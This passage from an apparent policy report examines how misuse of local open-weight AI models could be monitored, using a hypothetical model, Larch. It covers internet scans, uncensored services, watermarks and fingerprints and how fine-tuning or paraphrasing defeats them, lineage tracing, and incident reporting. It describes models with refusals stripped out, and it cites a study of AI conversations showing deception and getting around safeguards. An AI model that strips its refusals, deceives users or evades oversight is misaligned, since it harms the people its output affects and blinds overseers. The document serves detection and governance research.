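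The monitoring does not depend on such norms, because anyone can search public repositories without the suppliers' agreement. Sokhansanj has published the code for his search, and a public institute could run it every month. The search would still miss unlabelled and private models.

### A scan for machines that answer

Repositories show which models people can download, and researchers can scan the internet to find out what some of those people run. *Silent Brothers*, a January 2026 report by SentinelLABS, the research arm of a security company, describes a search for computers running Ollama. SentinelLABS worked with Censys, which maps devices connected to the internet.

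Ollama normally accepts requests only from its own machine, but the user can change a setting to let other computers reach it. If nothing else blocks the connection, anyone on the internet can then query the machine for a list of its models and their capabilities. Over 293 days of scanning, the researchers recorded 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts (machines that responded) in 130 countries.

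Far fewer than 175,108 hosts were reachable at any one time. The researchers saw 36 percent of the hosts only once. About 23,000 hosts, or 13 percent, appeared more than 100 times each and produced nearly 76 percent of all observations. That is about 240 observations for each of these hosts and about 11 for each of the rest. If the researchers told hosts apart by internet address, they may also have counted some home computers several times, because many internet providers change their customers' addresses.

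More than 48 percent of hosts listed tool calling as a capability, which SentinelLABS treats as a sign that people have set them up to act on other systems. This probably overstates how many are set up that way, because a model can support tools even if its owner has never connected it to an email account or a folder of files.

At least 201 hosts, about 0.1 percent of the total, had standard "uncensored" instructions that told the model to drop its safeguards. SentinelLABS calls the count a lower bound because the researchers could find only instructions that were visible from outside and followed a known template. The count also leaves out a more important group, models whose refusals someone has removed from the weights. These models need no special instructions, so a machine running the hobbyist's version of Larch would not be among the 201. A later scan could look for such machines by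 searching the lists of installed models for words like "abliterated".

The researchers could not determine the network type for 16 to 19 percent of hosts, depending on the classification used. On this basis, SentinelLABS describes nearly a fifth of the infrastructure as anonymous. The true share of anonymous hosts is surely larger, because knowing the network type does not identify the operator. If a host is on a home connection, usually only the internet provider can identify the household.

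### Why the exposed machines are a poor sample

To get from exposed hosts to all installations of Ollama, one would need to know how many installations are exposed:

total installations = exposed hosts ÷ share of installations that are exposed

The 175,108 hosts would imply about 1.75 million installations if one in ten were exposed, or about 175 million if one in a thousand were. The scan doesn't measure the share exposed, so it can't establish the total. It also leaves out everyone who uses another program, such as llama.cpp, or a model built into a phone.

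The exposed hosts are also atypical of local use. A person who chats with a model on a laptop has no reason to change Ollama's setting. People who do change it include those who want to reach one machine from several devices and those who run a service on a rented server. Large cloud companies accounted for 32 percent of the hosts, so many were not strictly local. A hospital server behind a firewall would not appear in the scan.

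It is therefore impossible to say whether 0.1 percent is too high or too low for local use as a whole. People with something to hide have good reason to keep the default setting, which would raise the share among hidden users, but most people who use a model for office work are hidden too, which would lower it.

The scan is better evidence than the download counts of whether people run compressed or full versions of models. Compressed versions made up 47.5 percent of the altered models that Sokhansanj could classify but only 10.1 percent of their downloads, and he concluded that people mostly use the full versions. On the exposed hosts, 72 percent of the formats that SentinelLABS observed were 4-bit, which is compressed, and only 19 percent were 16-bit. The two studies cover different models, since the scan included unaltered ones. But the download counts may understate the use of compressed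 versions, because Sokhansanj counted every model without a compression label as uncompressed, and a user can download a full version and compress it at home. A regulator deciding which versions to test for lost safeguards should probably start with the 4-bit ones.

Scans are also useful because the operators of exposed machines may not realise that strangers can reach them. SentinelLABS warns that criminals could use these machines to write spam or phishing messages at the owner's expense, or disguise their own traffic by sending it through the owner's home connection. Investigators might then trace that traffic to the victim. A cloud company can warn a customer or shut down a server, but nobody has similar power over a home computer.

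### Cases in which someone identified the model

Download counts and internet scans reveal little about what people do with their models. Researchers who start from suspected misuse instead have to find out which model was involved, which is easiest when the misuse takes place on a public website.

Lin and colleagues collected 853 AI services that advertised uncensored content and narrowed them to 188 that seemed to offer uncensored text. They identified models behind 65 of these services, 52 of which used at least one open model without safeguards. In 30 of the 52 cases, the researchers recognised the model from network traffic. For the others, they relied on the site's settings page or online discussions. Most of the 52 offered sexual role-play, and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code. One reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month.

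The researchers could not identify the models behind the other 123 services, even though each had a website they could examine. Of the 52 services whose models they did identify, 71 percent also offered closed models or models that still had safeguards, so a harmful text from one of these sites could have come from one of those or from a model without safeguards. All these services run their models on servers for paying customers or visitors, whereas a person running a model privately has no settings page that researchers could read.

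Program code is another good source, because a program that relies on a model usually has to name it. 10a Labs classed 411 of the 1,643 GitHub programs it found, or 25 percent, as explicitly malicious, meaning their developers had designed them for purposes such as fraud or writing malware. The rest could also serve harmless purposes. These programs show what their developers intended, but not that anyone used them against a victim. The evidence is somewhat firmer for WormGPT and EscapeGPT, two chatbots that sellers marketed on criminal forums. Lin and colleagues cite reports that both ran on GPT-J, an early open-weight model.

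If a criminal only uses a model to help write malware, the finished program runs without the model and may contain no sign of it. In one demonstration that Sokhansanj cites, researchers drafted ransomware with an altered model and then improved it with a more capable model that still had its safeguards. An analyst who found such a program would have trouble showing that AI was involved, let alone that one of the models no longer refused requests.

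Much of the public evidence about private use comes from what people write about themselves. In May 2026 Michigan Public reported two examples. The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, said that a member of a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on a building. The security company Alice said that a cybercrime forum user who wanted AI to make scam calls received a recommendation for a tool that removes refusals. The anonymous chat room boast may be untrue, and the forum user may not have followed the advice. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings about models without safeguards on three underground forums, some with instructions for beginners. Such posts are good evidence of interest among criminals, but they rarely connect a model with a particular victim.

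Fraudulent messages and abuse images usually reach investigators without any information about the model used. Investigators cannot tell from the content whether a local model made this material, because people have also used popular hosted chatbots to plan violence and to make synthetic images of child abuse. They cannot tell from a missing AI label either, since local users can leave labels out.

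A seized computer can show which model an offender used, since the weights and saved conversations may still be on its disk. But the police need a suspect before they can seize anything. They can also often prove fraud or possession of abuse images without identifying the model, so they have little reason to record it. Known cases are therefore a poor guide to how much harm local models do.

### Public traces and comparisons with hosted services

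Open-source intelligence means collecting and comparing information that anyone can obtain, such as online posts, company records and published code. It can uncover AI failures that no company has reported. Bollinger and colleagues describe a Centre for Long-Term Resilience project that examined over 183,000 conversations with AI systems that users had shared publicly between October 2025 and March 2026. It found 698 credible incidents of behaviour such as deceiving users or getting around safeguards. The monthly number of incidents rose almost fivefold, though part of the rise could be due to people sharing more conversations.

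The same method would work for a local model if its user posted the conversation. But a landlord who is satisfied with Larch's choice of tenants has no reason to post it, and a fraudster has good reason to keep it private.

Bollinger and colleagues conclude that outsiders can observe "close to zero" traces of a system that runs entirely on its operator's hardware. The two exceptions they list are data that leaks into public view and flaws that an AI agent introduces into public code, and they warn that even this short list makes detection look easier than it is. One expert they interviewed said that an agent on a personal computer looks just like its owner from outside, because it uses the same device, browser and connection. Another, who had worked in security detection, described years of attempts to flag unusual behaviour automatically and said "we never really succeeded at that". The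 study concerns AI systems that escape human control, but a person who misuses a local model would be at least as hard to spot.

Public databases of AI incidents may therefore hold the only outside record of a harm. A rejected tenant could report the landlord's system to one, but would first have to suspect that AI made the decision. Bollinger and colleagues add that no government or company is committed to investigating the reports.

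Tse and colleagues suggest estimating misuse of open-weight models from the abuse that companies see on similar hosted services. If those companies noticed a new kind of investment scam, a regulator could reasonably suspect that people were also using local models for it. Tse and colleagues concede that such indirect methods "do not close the visibility gap".

Their approach is useful for learning what kinds of misuse exist, but it can mislead a regulator about how much there is. Suppose 1,000 fraudsters use a hosted service, and the company catches them so often that 600 switch to local models. The company would see fraud fall by 60 percent, although the number of fraudsters had not changed. Regulators may therefore learn less about abuse elsewhere from hosting companies' figures as those companies get better at stopping it on their own services.

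Services that host open-weight models offer a closer comparison, but the best-known source, OpenRouter, has gaps. Longpre and colleagues decided against using its data because its users and selection of models are too limited. The data is even less useful for studying altered models, since only one of the 529 models on OpenRouter was uncensored when Sokhansanj checked in October 2025. The websites that Lin and colleagues found would be more informative, because their customers already want a model that does not refuse. But companies that advertise no restrictions may not want to record what their customers ask, or to show those records to a regulator.

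## Identifying a model from its weights or its output

Investigators may have a harmful text or a file of weights without knowing which model they are dealing with. Researchers are developing technical ways to find out, which address three different questions:

- Which model produced this text or image?
- Which original model does this file descend from?
- Did the developer train this model in the way it claims?

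A method that helps with one question may not help with another. For instance, an expert could show that the file on the landlord's laptop descends from Larch and still not know whether that copy wrote a particular rejection email.

### Watermarks in text

A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's output that readers don't notice but a detector can find. An influential early method comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, who designed it for companies that keep their weights private. For each new token, the software

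1. uses the previous token and a secret rule to pick a random-looking part of the vocabulary, for example half of it, as favoured;
2. slightly raises the scores of the favoured tokens;
3. chooses the next token as usual.

Anyone who knows the rule can work out from the text alone which tokens were favoured at each point. People who don't know it will use favoured tokens about half the time, and a watermarked model will use them more often. The test is

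z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

where T is the number of tokens in the text, g is how many of them were favoured, and γ is the share of the vocabulary that the rule favours each time. The top line is the number of favoured tokens beyond what chance would produce, and the bottom line is the standard deviation. If 140 of 200 tokens are favoured and γ is 0.5, z is (140 − 100) / √50, or about 5.7. The probability of a score this high by chance is less than one in ten million.

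Kirchenbauer and colleagues treat a text as watermarked if its z-score is above 4, which should wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts. A platform that checked a million human-written posts would flag about 30. In one experiment the test detected 98.4 percent of watermarked passages of 200 tokens. The test works less well on predictable text, because the software can influence the choice of words only where several would fit. After "Barack", for example, the next word is almost always "Obama".

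Companies now use watermarks in commercial models. Anthropic says its models released after 2 August 2026 carry a version of SynthID-Text, which also uses a secret key to favour some tokens. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to confirm this for Claude Fable 5.1 without the key. A published test found nothing in ten attempts. A redesigned test found a suspicious pattern, but the model refused some versions of the prompt much more often than others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules he had set in advance. An open model without a watermark also produced an effect of the same size. The evidence became stronger when Anthropic later listed two comparison models as watermarked and one of them began to show the same pattern. A regulator would still need the key or access to the company's detector to get a reliable answer.

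### Why an operator can leave the watermark out

The software that runs the model adds these watermarks, and they are not in the weights. A user of a hosted service receives only the finished text, so he cannot skip the step that adds the mark. But if Larch's developer publishes the weights, the landlord can run them in a program that chooses tokens without the watermark's bias. He doesn't have to break anything, and may not know that a watermark was available. The same difficulty applies to laws that require labels on synthetic content.

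A developer can instead train the watermark into the weights, so that the model produces marked text even when run with ordinary software. Xue, Zhao and colleagues (2025) do this in *OpenMarkX* by training a model to imitate a watermarked version of itself. Their method, OpenMark, adjusts the watermark's pattern during training so that the model can learn it easily. It also trains the model to keep the pattern when someone changes the weights.

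They tested it on Llama 3 8B with texts of about 200 tokens. The table gives the share of marked texts the detector recognised when its threshold was set to wrongly flag about 1 percent of human-written texts.

| Change to the model | OpenMark | Best of three earlier methods |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 84% |
| Compression to 4 bits (GPTQ) | 79% | 81% |
| Fine-tuning on maths, 300 steps | 43% | 22% |
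| Fine-tuning on maths, 1,500 steps | 17% | 8% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 28% | 14% |

Compression does fairly little damage to the signal, while fine-tuning and merging destroy most of it. The merging result may be too pessimistic for a new model, because others can't merge it with the unmarked original if the developer never publishes that original. Users can also weaken the signal by rewording the text. The detector recognised 32 percent of marked texts after another model had paraphrased them once, and 17 percent after three rounds.

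Other methods change the weights directly. *OpenStamp* (2026) builds the watermark into the layer that produces the token scores, and reports that the watermark survives paraphrasing and fine-tuning better than earlier methods. GaussMark, which *MarkTune* (2025) tries to improve, adds secret random noise to some of the weights. Xue and colleagues point out that GaussMark's detector needs the user's prompt as well as the answer, and an investigator with a scam email rarely has the prompt.

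Tse and colleagues warn that people can remove any such mark by fine-tuning or editing the weights. A greater limitation at present is that developers may not be adding marks at all. Casper and colleagues found no mention of watermarks or other ways to trace a model in the documentation for the ten popular model families they examined, or for the image and video models most associated with deepfakes.

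### Secret questions and patterns of answers

A model fingerprint identifies a model rather than a particular text. Unlike a file's digital fingerprint, it is supposed to survive changes to the weights.

A developer can plant a fingerprint by training the model to give an unusual answer to a secret question. For example, a model called Larch might respond to a meaningless string of letters with "copper umbrella". If an unidentified chatbot gives the same answer, it probably runs on Larch or a derivative. Chain & Hash, a method covered in the survey *Digital Fingerprinting on Multimedia* (2024), uses several questions and selects their answers with a cryptographic function, which makes it harder to claim ownership falsely.

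The investigator only needs to send the model questions. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that its planted fingerprints survived compression and, in most of the models tested, fine-tuning on general instructions or medical conversations. Results vary by method and by how the model was altered. *CTCC* (2025) found that one rival method, ProFlingo, coped better with merging and fine-tuning than with pruning, which removes some of the weights. A secret question may work only a few times, because once it becomes public, anyone can train the model to answer it differently.

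If the developer planted nothing to identify the model, an investigator can look for similarities in how two models behave. *SetPrint* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) sends both models the same prompts, then versions with some letters swapped. It converts the answers into numbers that represent their meaning and measures how each typing error changes those numbers. A derivative should react to the same errors much as its original does. The comparison takes 200 answers from each model.

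Han and colleagues tested this on 149 models and variants, including fine-tuned and compressed ones. With the threshold set so that 1 percent of unrelated pairs would count as matches, SetPrint found about 40 percent of the derived models. A method that can read the model's internal calculations found 63 percent. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) attributes this kind of gap to randomness in a model's answers, which vary between queries while its weights stay the same.

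### Tracing a file to its original

More than 60 percent of the models on Hugging Face name no parent, according to research that Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, cite. Their free tool tries to find the parent from the weights. It relies on the fact that fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, while models that developers trained separately have unrelated weights even if they share a design. The tool

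1. reads the start of the file, which lists the model's layers;
2. takes samples of weights from the same positions in each model;
3. compares them with samples from 37 well-known originals in four ways, including how similar the weights are and how their spread varies from layer to layer;
4. combines the results into a probability, and reports a match only at 90 percent or more.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, this takes about two minutes on an ordinary computer and requires downloading only 100 to 300 MB instead of 15 GB. Bin Adil and Aamir tried the tool on 13 models whose parents the developers had documented. It found the right parent every time and correctly reported no match in all 107 comparisons with wrong ones. These results are good, but the test was small. A tool with a true error rate of nearly 3 percent could also make no mistakes in 107 comparisons.

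Compressed models can often still be identified from their weights. On a scale where identical weights score 1, a 4-bit copy of Mistral 7B in llama.cpp's format scored 0.998 against its original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. At 4 bits or fewer, however, the tool cannot distinguish the effects of compression from those of light fine-tuning. It also cannot fully read files compressed with GPTQ or AWQ, the two methods that weakened refusals the most in Kadadekar's tests.

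The tool can even estimate the recipe of a merged model. Most merging methods roughly average the parents' weights, so the samples from the merged model are roughly the same average of the parents' samples:

y ≈ α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + …

Here y is the sample from the merged model, each x is a sample from one parent, and each α is that parent's share. The tool searches for the best-fitting shares that add up to 1. For one model with published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. But the user has to list the possible parents, and the estimated shares can be misleading if the list leaves out a real one.

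Distillation, in which a model learns from another model's answers, leaves no trace that such a tool can find. The small models that DeepSeek trained on R1's output would match Qwen or Llama, whose weights they started from, not R1. Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can also rearrange its weights without changing its behaviour. One of the four comparisons is designed to withstand this, but Bin Adil and Aamir do not claim to catch someone determined to evade detection.

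Other research supports the general approach. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) used weights alone to separate fine-tuned, merged, pruned and compressed descendants from independent and distilled models. Its method also correctly classified ten public models, three related to Llama 2 and seven unrelated. But *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that direct comparisons of weights, including one of the four comparisons modelDNA uses, became less reliable for some fine-tuned models. *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that methods developed for text models work poorly on models that also handle other media such as images.

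Similarity does not show which of two related models came first. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to infer the order without reading the weights, by measuring the probability each model assigns to certain example texts. Fine-tuning makes the training examples more probable, and later descendants inherit the change. The method picked the right parent 74 percent of the time, whereas guessing would be right about 17 percent of the time in most of the tests. But it needs the original training examples and a full list of the tasks the models were trained on, and nobody outside the hobbyist's circle is likely to have either for the altered version of Larch.

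A mistaken match can be damaging. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight patterns in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied copying the model. Bin Adil and Aamir note that the figure meant little until people could compare it with the 0.3 to 0.7 typical of unrelated models, and that no neutral party could repeat the analysis.

Casper and colleagues think that tracing every model on Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, but a regulator could start with a smaller group. At two minutes each, checking the 3,471 altered models that 10a Labs found would take one computer about five days. Larger models might take longer. A model's ancestry doesn't show whether it refuses dangerous requests, so the regulator would still have to test for that, but ancestry helps to decide which models to test first. Ogawa and colleagues cite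 evidence that prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards work better on its descendants than on unrelated models.

### Proof of how a developer trained a model

Proof of training would let a developer show that a set of weights came from a particular training process. Casper and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that can do this without revealing the training data. A developer could prove, for instance, that it had left out a certain type of harmful data or applied a specific safety procedure. A hospital that buys a fine-tuned model could then check the supplier's claims without relying on the supplier's word.

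These methods are currently too expensive for models with billions of parameters and trillions of pieces of training data. They also work best for simple facts, such as whether the training data included a given document. Many safety procedures are too complicated to express in a form that a computer can verify. Even a valid proof would show only what the developer did, and the model might still behave badly. The proof also wouldn't cover the hobbyist's version of Larch, because its weights are no longer the ones the proof describes. Checking which weights a machine is running is a separate problem, for which some researchers propose hardware attestation.

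### Labels that people choose to add

Besides being hard to enforce, compulsory labels would undermine the privacy of local use, according to Sokhansanj. He proposes voluntary labels based on three principles:

- Open-source communities would set the standards and enforce them through peer review, reputation and moderation.
- Labels would benefit the people who use them, for instance by helping journalists, researchers and programmers to prove authorship.
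- Free tools for detecting likely AI content would supplement the labels.

Governments and charities could help pay for the tools, and people who use them might receive some protection from liability. Someone writing about a sensitive political subject could remain anonymous. Sokhansanj accepts that the system would be hard to run and calls his proposal a starting point.

Such labels would be most useful to people who want others to trust their work, while fraudsters would leave them out. A newspaper, for example, could label its AI-generated illustrations, and readers would learn to expect this from reputable publishers.

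### From a seized file to an unsigned email

An investigator with a seized file can learn the most about a model. Even if the file matches no published version, a tool such as modelDNA can probably identify the model it was derived from. The investigator can also run the model to see what it refuses, but neither step shows who altered the weights.

An investigator can test a public endpoint, meaning a website or server that answers questions, by asking any secret questions the developer planted. The answers could expose a server that gives a false name for its model. Without planted questions, the evidence is much weaker. If each comparison has a 1 percent chance of a false match, comparing the endpoint with 37 unrelated original models gives roughly a 31 percent chance of at least one false match. The operator's instructions and filters could also change the answers. A match would justify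 asking the operator or the hosting company for records, but not much more.

Larch is hardest to identify from a single text, even if its weights contain a watermark. Suppose Larch wrote 100 of 10,000 emails, and a detector flags 92 percent of Larch's emails and 1 percent of the others. It would flag 92 emails from Larch and 99 from elsewhere, so just over half of the flagged emails would come from another source. If fine-tuning had reduced the detection rate to 17 percent, only 17 of the 116 flagged emails would be Larch's.

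Several texts from the same sender are much better evidence than one. At that 17 percent rate, the detector would flag at least three of 20 emails from Larch about two times in three. It would flag that many of 20 emails from another source about once in a thousand times, provided the errors are independent. They may not be, because a writer whose style misleads the detector once could easily mislead it again.

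## Reports from the people and organisations that run or host models

The clinic whose model recommended ten times the safe dose knows which copy of Larch it was running, what the nurse typed and what happened to the patient. Nobody could learn these things from a text or a file of weights alone. Repositories and hosting companies also hold useful records. If all of them had a reason to report and recorded the right details, an oversight body could learn a lot without watching anyone's computer.

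### The overdose as an incident report

Before anyone can report an incident, someone has to notice that the model was at fault, and the doctors in intensive care may blame the nurse instead. Even at companies with automatic monitoring, the monitors miss many incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites research on generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents. A clinic that runs a model on its own server probably relies entirely on its staff to notice problems.

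If the clinic does report the overdose, what it records depends on the form. The European Commission's draft template has fields for a product's number in the EU database, its serial or batch number and its software version. The first report needs only a likely cause. A proposal from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls for technical documents such as model cards, while the OECD's framework includes more questions about the setting, including how independently the system acts. The Commission's template suits a product bought from a vendor, but the clinic's tool has no serial number, and the name "Larch" could mean the original, the volunteer's compressed copy, the hobbyist's altered version or the clinic's own fine-tuned one.

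The clinic built the tool, so it would also have to investigate it. Sidhu and colleagues explain that an investigator needs records of what users and the system did, and of any changes to the system's design or permissions. Deleting the model would destroy some of the best evidence. If the clinic keeps the file, investigators can run the same weights with the same prompt and settings to see whether the error recurs. This is often harder with an online service. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note that users may not know which version of an online product they used, and may be unable to reproduce a fault once the company has fixed it.

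Suppose the investigators trace the error to the hobbyist's alterations. Other clinics would need a warning, but organisations that receive reports of AI flaws do not normally pass them on. Anyone who wants to tell several developers and databases about a flaw usually has to fill in a separate form for each.

### The reporting systems of 2026

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 forms and proposed forms, most of which they consulted between July 2025 and January 2026. Six of them show the range:

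| Form | Systems it covers | Anonymous reports | Required fields | Total fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Any | Yes | 7 | 19 |
| AIAAIC, a similar public database | Any | No | 9 | 10 |
| CERT Coordination Center, which handles software flaws | Any | Yes | 13 | 23–29 |
| MITRE ATLAS, which collects attacks on AI | Any | No | 15 | 53 |
| Anthropic's security form | Anthropic's own | Yes | 5 | 9–20 |
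| OpenAI's content form | OpenAI's own | No | 6–9 | 12–15 |

Only three of the 12 accept anonymous reports. Four belong to developers and cover only their own products, so the clinic could not use them to report a fault in Larch.

In April, *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) put the two best-known public collections, the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor, at 1,460 and 9,218 incidents respectively. The OECD's monitor also held 5,312 "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to an incident. Adding the two incident totals together would be misleading because the collections probably share many sources, and *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) warns that the same incident can appear in several databases, or even twice in one.

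Both collections also depend heavily on the news, so they miss failures that journalists don't cover. *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) reports that a search of financial regulators' websites found 20 trading errors since 2010 attributable to AI-driven systems. None appeared in any of four AI incident databases. Trading software has little in common with a chatbot, and 20 cases is a small sample. But those errors were public, and an overdose that a clinic handles internally is even less likely to reach a database.

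The totals do not show how many incidents involved local models, and the forms rarely collect enough detail to work it out. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that to fix a fault they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user was. Most forms ask only for the model's name, or leave the other details to a free-text box. Newer proposals ask for more detail. Sidhu and colleagues have drafted a template that asks for the model version and the deployment configuration. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which covers AI agents, requires technical fields about how each failure happened and marks a field as missing if the evidence doesn't support an answer.

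For an open-weight model, a useful form would need four more items:

- the file's digital fingerprint;
- the original model and any known alterations, including the method of compression;
- the program, standing instructions and connected tools;
- whether the model ran on the operator's own hardware, a rented server or a hosted service, with "unknown" as a permitted answer.

A regulator with ten reports about Larch could then tell whether they concerned one faulty file or ten different ones. Sidhu and colleagues list as unsolved the related question of how to count harm from one model across many separate deployments. One way would be to keep a single entry for the faulty file and link each overdose to it.

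The tool that Longpre and colleagues built, also called FLARE-AI, makes it easier to spread a warning because one report, with six required fields, can go to several developers, security agencies and databases. It can also create the report without storing it on a server or asking who the reporter is, which suits people who chose local AI for privacy. The 49 experts consulted on its design came from 32 organisations, including Hugging Face, OpenAI and Google. But its effect on the number of reports has not yet been measured, and it does not yet handle flaws that pass from one model to another through fine-tuning, which may be how the clinic's copy acquired its fault.

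Someone who discovers that a downloaded image model produces child sexual abuse material may break the law by keeping or sending the evidence. Of the 12 forms, only the AI Incident Database's gives guidance on this. FLARE-AI has a question about such material at the start and directs anyone reporting it to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report.

### Why a clinic might stay silent

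If the clinic reported the overdose, it would give its regulator and the patient's lawyers evidence against itself, and other clinics would get most of the benefit. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025), a study of India, finds that companies hesitate to report AI failures, have little incentive to do so, and underreport when reporting is voluntary.

Sokhansanj proposes safe harbours, laws that would shield developers and users from liability if they took reasonable precautions and could not have anticipated the harm. He cites Ohio, where an organisation can avoid liability for a data breach if it had reasonable security controls and responded properly. Utah has a similar law. Critics object that such laws give powerful companies blanket immunity without making consumers safer. SB 813, a Californian bill from early 2025, offered protection to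 AI developers who accepted oversight by a body that the state's attorney general would designate, but it did not cover operators such as the clinic.

These laws reward precautions, and an organisation could qualify without reporting its failures to anyone outside. A US aviation scheme rewards the act of reporting. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule can report it to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. If the pilot does so within ten days, the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty, though not for crimes or accidents. Ansari (2026) concludes from this scheme, in *Beyond Training*, that AI incident reporting should be separate from liability and that investigators should be independent of both operators and regulators.

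The aviation scheme waives the regulator's penalties but does not affect injured people's claims. An AI scheme could do the same, sparing the clinic a fine if it reported promptly and honestly, while the patient kept the right to sue. Unlike the aviation scheme, it would need to cover accidents that had already hurt someone. The clinic might still fear the lawsuit more than the fine. A rule that the report could not be used as evidence in court would help, provided the patient could still obtain the underlying medical records.

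Evidence from software is encouraging but indirect. Longpre and colleagues cite research which found that disclosure of flaws by outsiders improved security and led companies to release fixes much sooner. Those outsiders were reporting other people's mistakes, so they had less to lose than a clinic admitting its own. The companies could also send their customers a fix, which Larch's developer cannot do. Regulators would learn most from safe harbours about accidents in fields such as medicine and law, because fraudsters would not report their own fraud even if promised immunity.

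### A register of professional use

The EU's database of high-risk systems leaves out private companies' use, so it would not tell an authority which clinics to warn. A register of professional deployments could fill this gap. For each model used in consequential decisions, it might record

- the organisation and a person to contact;
- the purpose, and who is affected;
- the original model, the file's fingerprint and any known alterations;
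- the connected tools;
- the dates of the last change and the last safety test.

The register would contain no prompts or answers. An authority that learned of a faulty file could search for its fingerprint and write to every organisation that had registered it.

Governments already keep registers of their own algorithms. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public ones in 2020, which describe what each system does, what data it uses and how people oversee it. The UK requires central government departments to publish similar records, but Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records in January 2025. Since departments have been slow to publish even when required to, a government should not expect thousands of clinics and law firms to fill in a long form.

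Canada requires federal agencies to assess proposed AI systems before using them. Sokhansanj describes the questionnaire they complete, which covers effects on people, data handling, procedural fairness and the system's complexity. He thinks the approach could be adapted to local AI with enough institutional support. However, the assessment goes out of date when someone replaces the model. Organisations could keep a register of models current with less work by taking entries from the software that already lists the files on their computers.

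The version details should probably stay confidential, because a public list of clinics with a known faulty model would also help attackers. Full logs should stay with the operator. Sidhu and colleagues warn that people can sometimes recover sensitive information from data even after the names are removed. After an incident, the authority could ask for the relevant extract.

### Warnings through repositories

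A repository can also help a developer find its users. On Hugging Face, a developer can "gate" a model, so people must log in and share their username and email address before downloading it. The developer can approve everyone automatically or review each request. Tse and colleagues list gated access as one option for models that are too risky for unrestricted release but acceptable with safeguards.

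A gate would give Larch's developer a list of addresses to send warnings to. The list would include the volunteer who compressed the model but not the clinic, which got its copy from the hobbyist. The repository could forward the warning to accounts that had published derivatives and display it on their pages. It would first have to find the derivatives by comparing weights, because most models on Hugging Face are listed without a parent model.

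Taking down a faulty model stops new downloads from that site but does not warn people who already have it. npm, a large repository of ordinary software, shows a warning when someone installs a package that its author has marked as outdated or unsafe. Programs such as Ollama could also warn people after installation, by regularly downloading a public list of faulty models' fingerprints and comparing it with the files on the user's machine. The comparison would happen on the device, so nobody else would learn which models the user had. Each altered copy of a model would need its own entry on the list.

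*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) suggests that repositories also require users to acknowledge the safety information before downloading a model, and restrict models that are repeatedly linked to misuse. Acknowledging the information would take a careful user a few seconds and might stop a clinic from choosing the hobbyist's version by mistake, but it would not stop anyone who wanted a model without refusals.

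### Hosts and companies that rent out computing power

A company that hosts open-weight models can add safeguards that the models lack. On its Vertex AI platform, for example, Google screens for suspected child abuse in images that customers send to Anthropic's models, in addition to Anthropic's own checks. Google normally keeps Vertex AI data for abuse monitoring for 90 days, and OpenAI keeps its data for 30 days by default, according to Ansari. A company that hosts open-weight models could do the same and publish figures for each model, such as how many customers use it and how many requests are blocked.

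Ansari rates 20 ways of governing models in use and finds that companies already sell the basic technology for 15 of them, including identity checks, output filters and rate limits. These ratings are largely one researcher's judgements, though a second person rated seven of the 20 and agreed exactly on five. The ratings apply to commercial services, not to models on users' own laptops.

Some researchers want cloud companies to check the identity of customers who rent computing power for advanced AI, much as banks check who opens an account. Such checks are practical for a few large customers with long training jobs. They work less well for small jobs, as the hobbyist's shows. Suppose he retrained Larch on 300 examples of 500 tokens each. By the rule of thumb for training, this takes

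6 × 30 billion × 150,000 ≈ 2.7 × 10¹⁶ operations,

which is less than a billionth of the 10²⁶ that triggered reporting under President Biden's revoked order. A threshold low enough to catch the hobbyist would also catch countless students and small businesses. Even a rule that covered every rental would miss him if he used his own graphics card, and the clinic runs the result without renting anything.

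Identity checks are more useful for the largest open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, because most people who want to run or retrain one have to rent servers. The checks will cover less as smaller models become more capable.

### Model cards for people who inherit a model

An operator who wants to report a fault accurately has to know what model it has. The usual source is the model card, a document that accompanies a model in a repository. Chae and colleagues examined the cards of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026:

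| What they looked for | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| Safety-related content | 376 | 75.2% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| A policy on acceptable use | 106 | 21.2% |

The figure for safety is probably too high, because the search relied on keywords that included ordinary words such as "capabilities" and "environment", which can appear in a card that has no safety information. Popular models did not have more thorough cards than others, so demand from users does not seem to be improving them.

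Chae and colleagues argue that these cards are inadequate for people who build on a model. Many give a general warning, such as that the model may produce harmful content, without explaining what the developer tested or when the safeguards failed. They also leave out what the researchers call "hidden heritage". A model trained on another model's answers can pick up that model's patterns of refusal along with its knowledge. A hospital that sees the model refuse a dangerous request cannot tell whether the developer trained it to do so or whether it is imitating another company's model.

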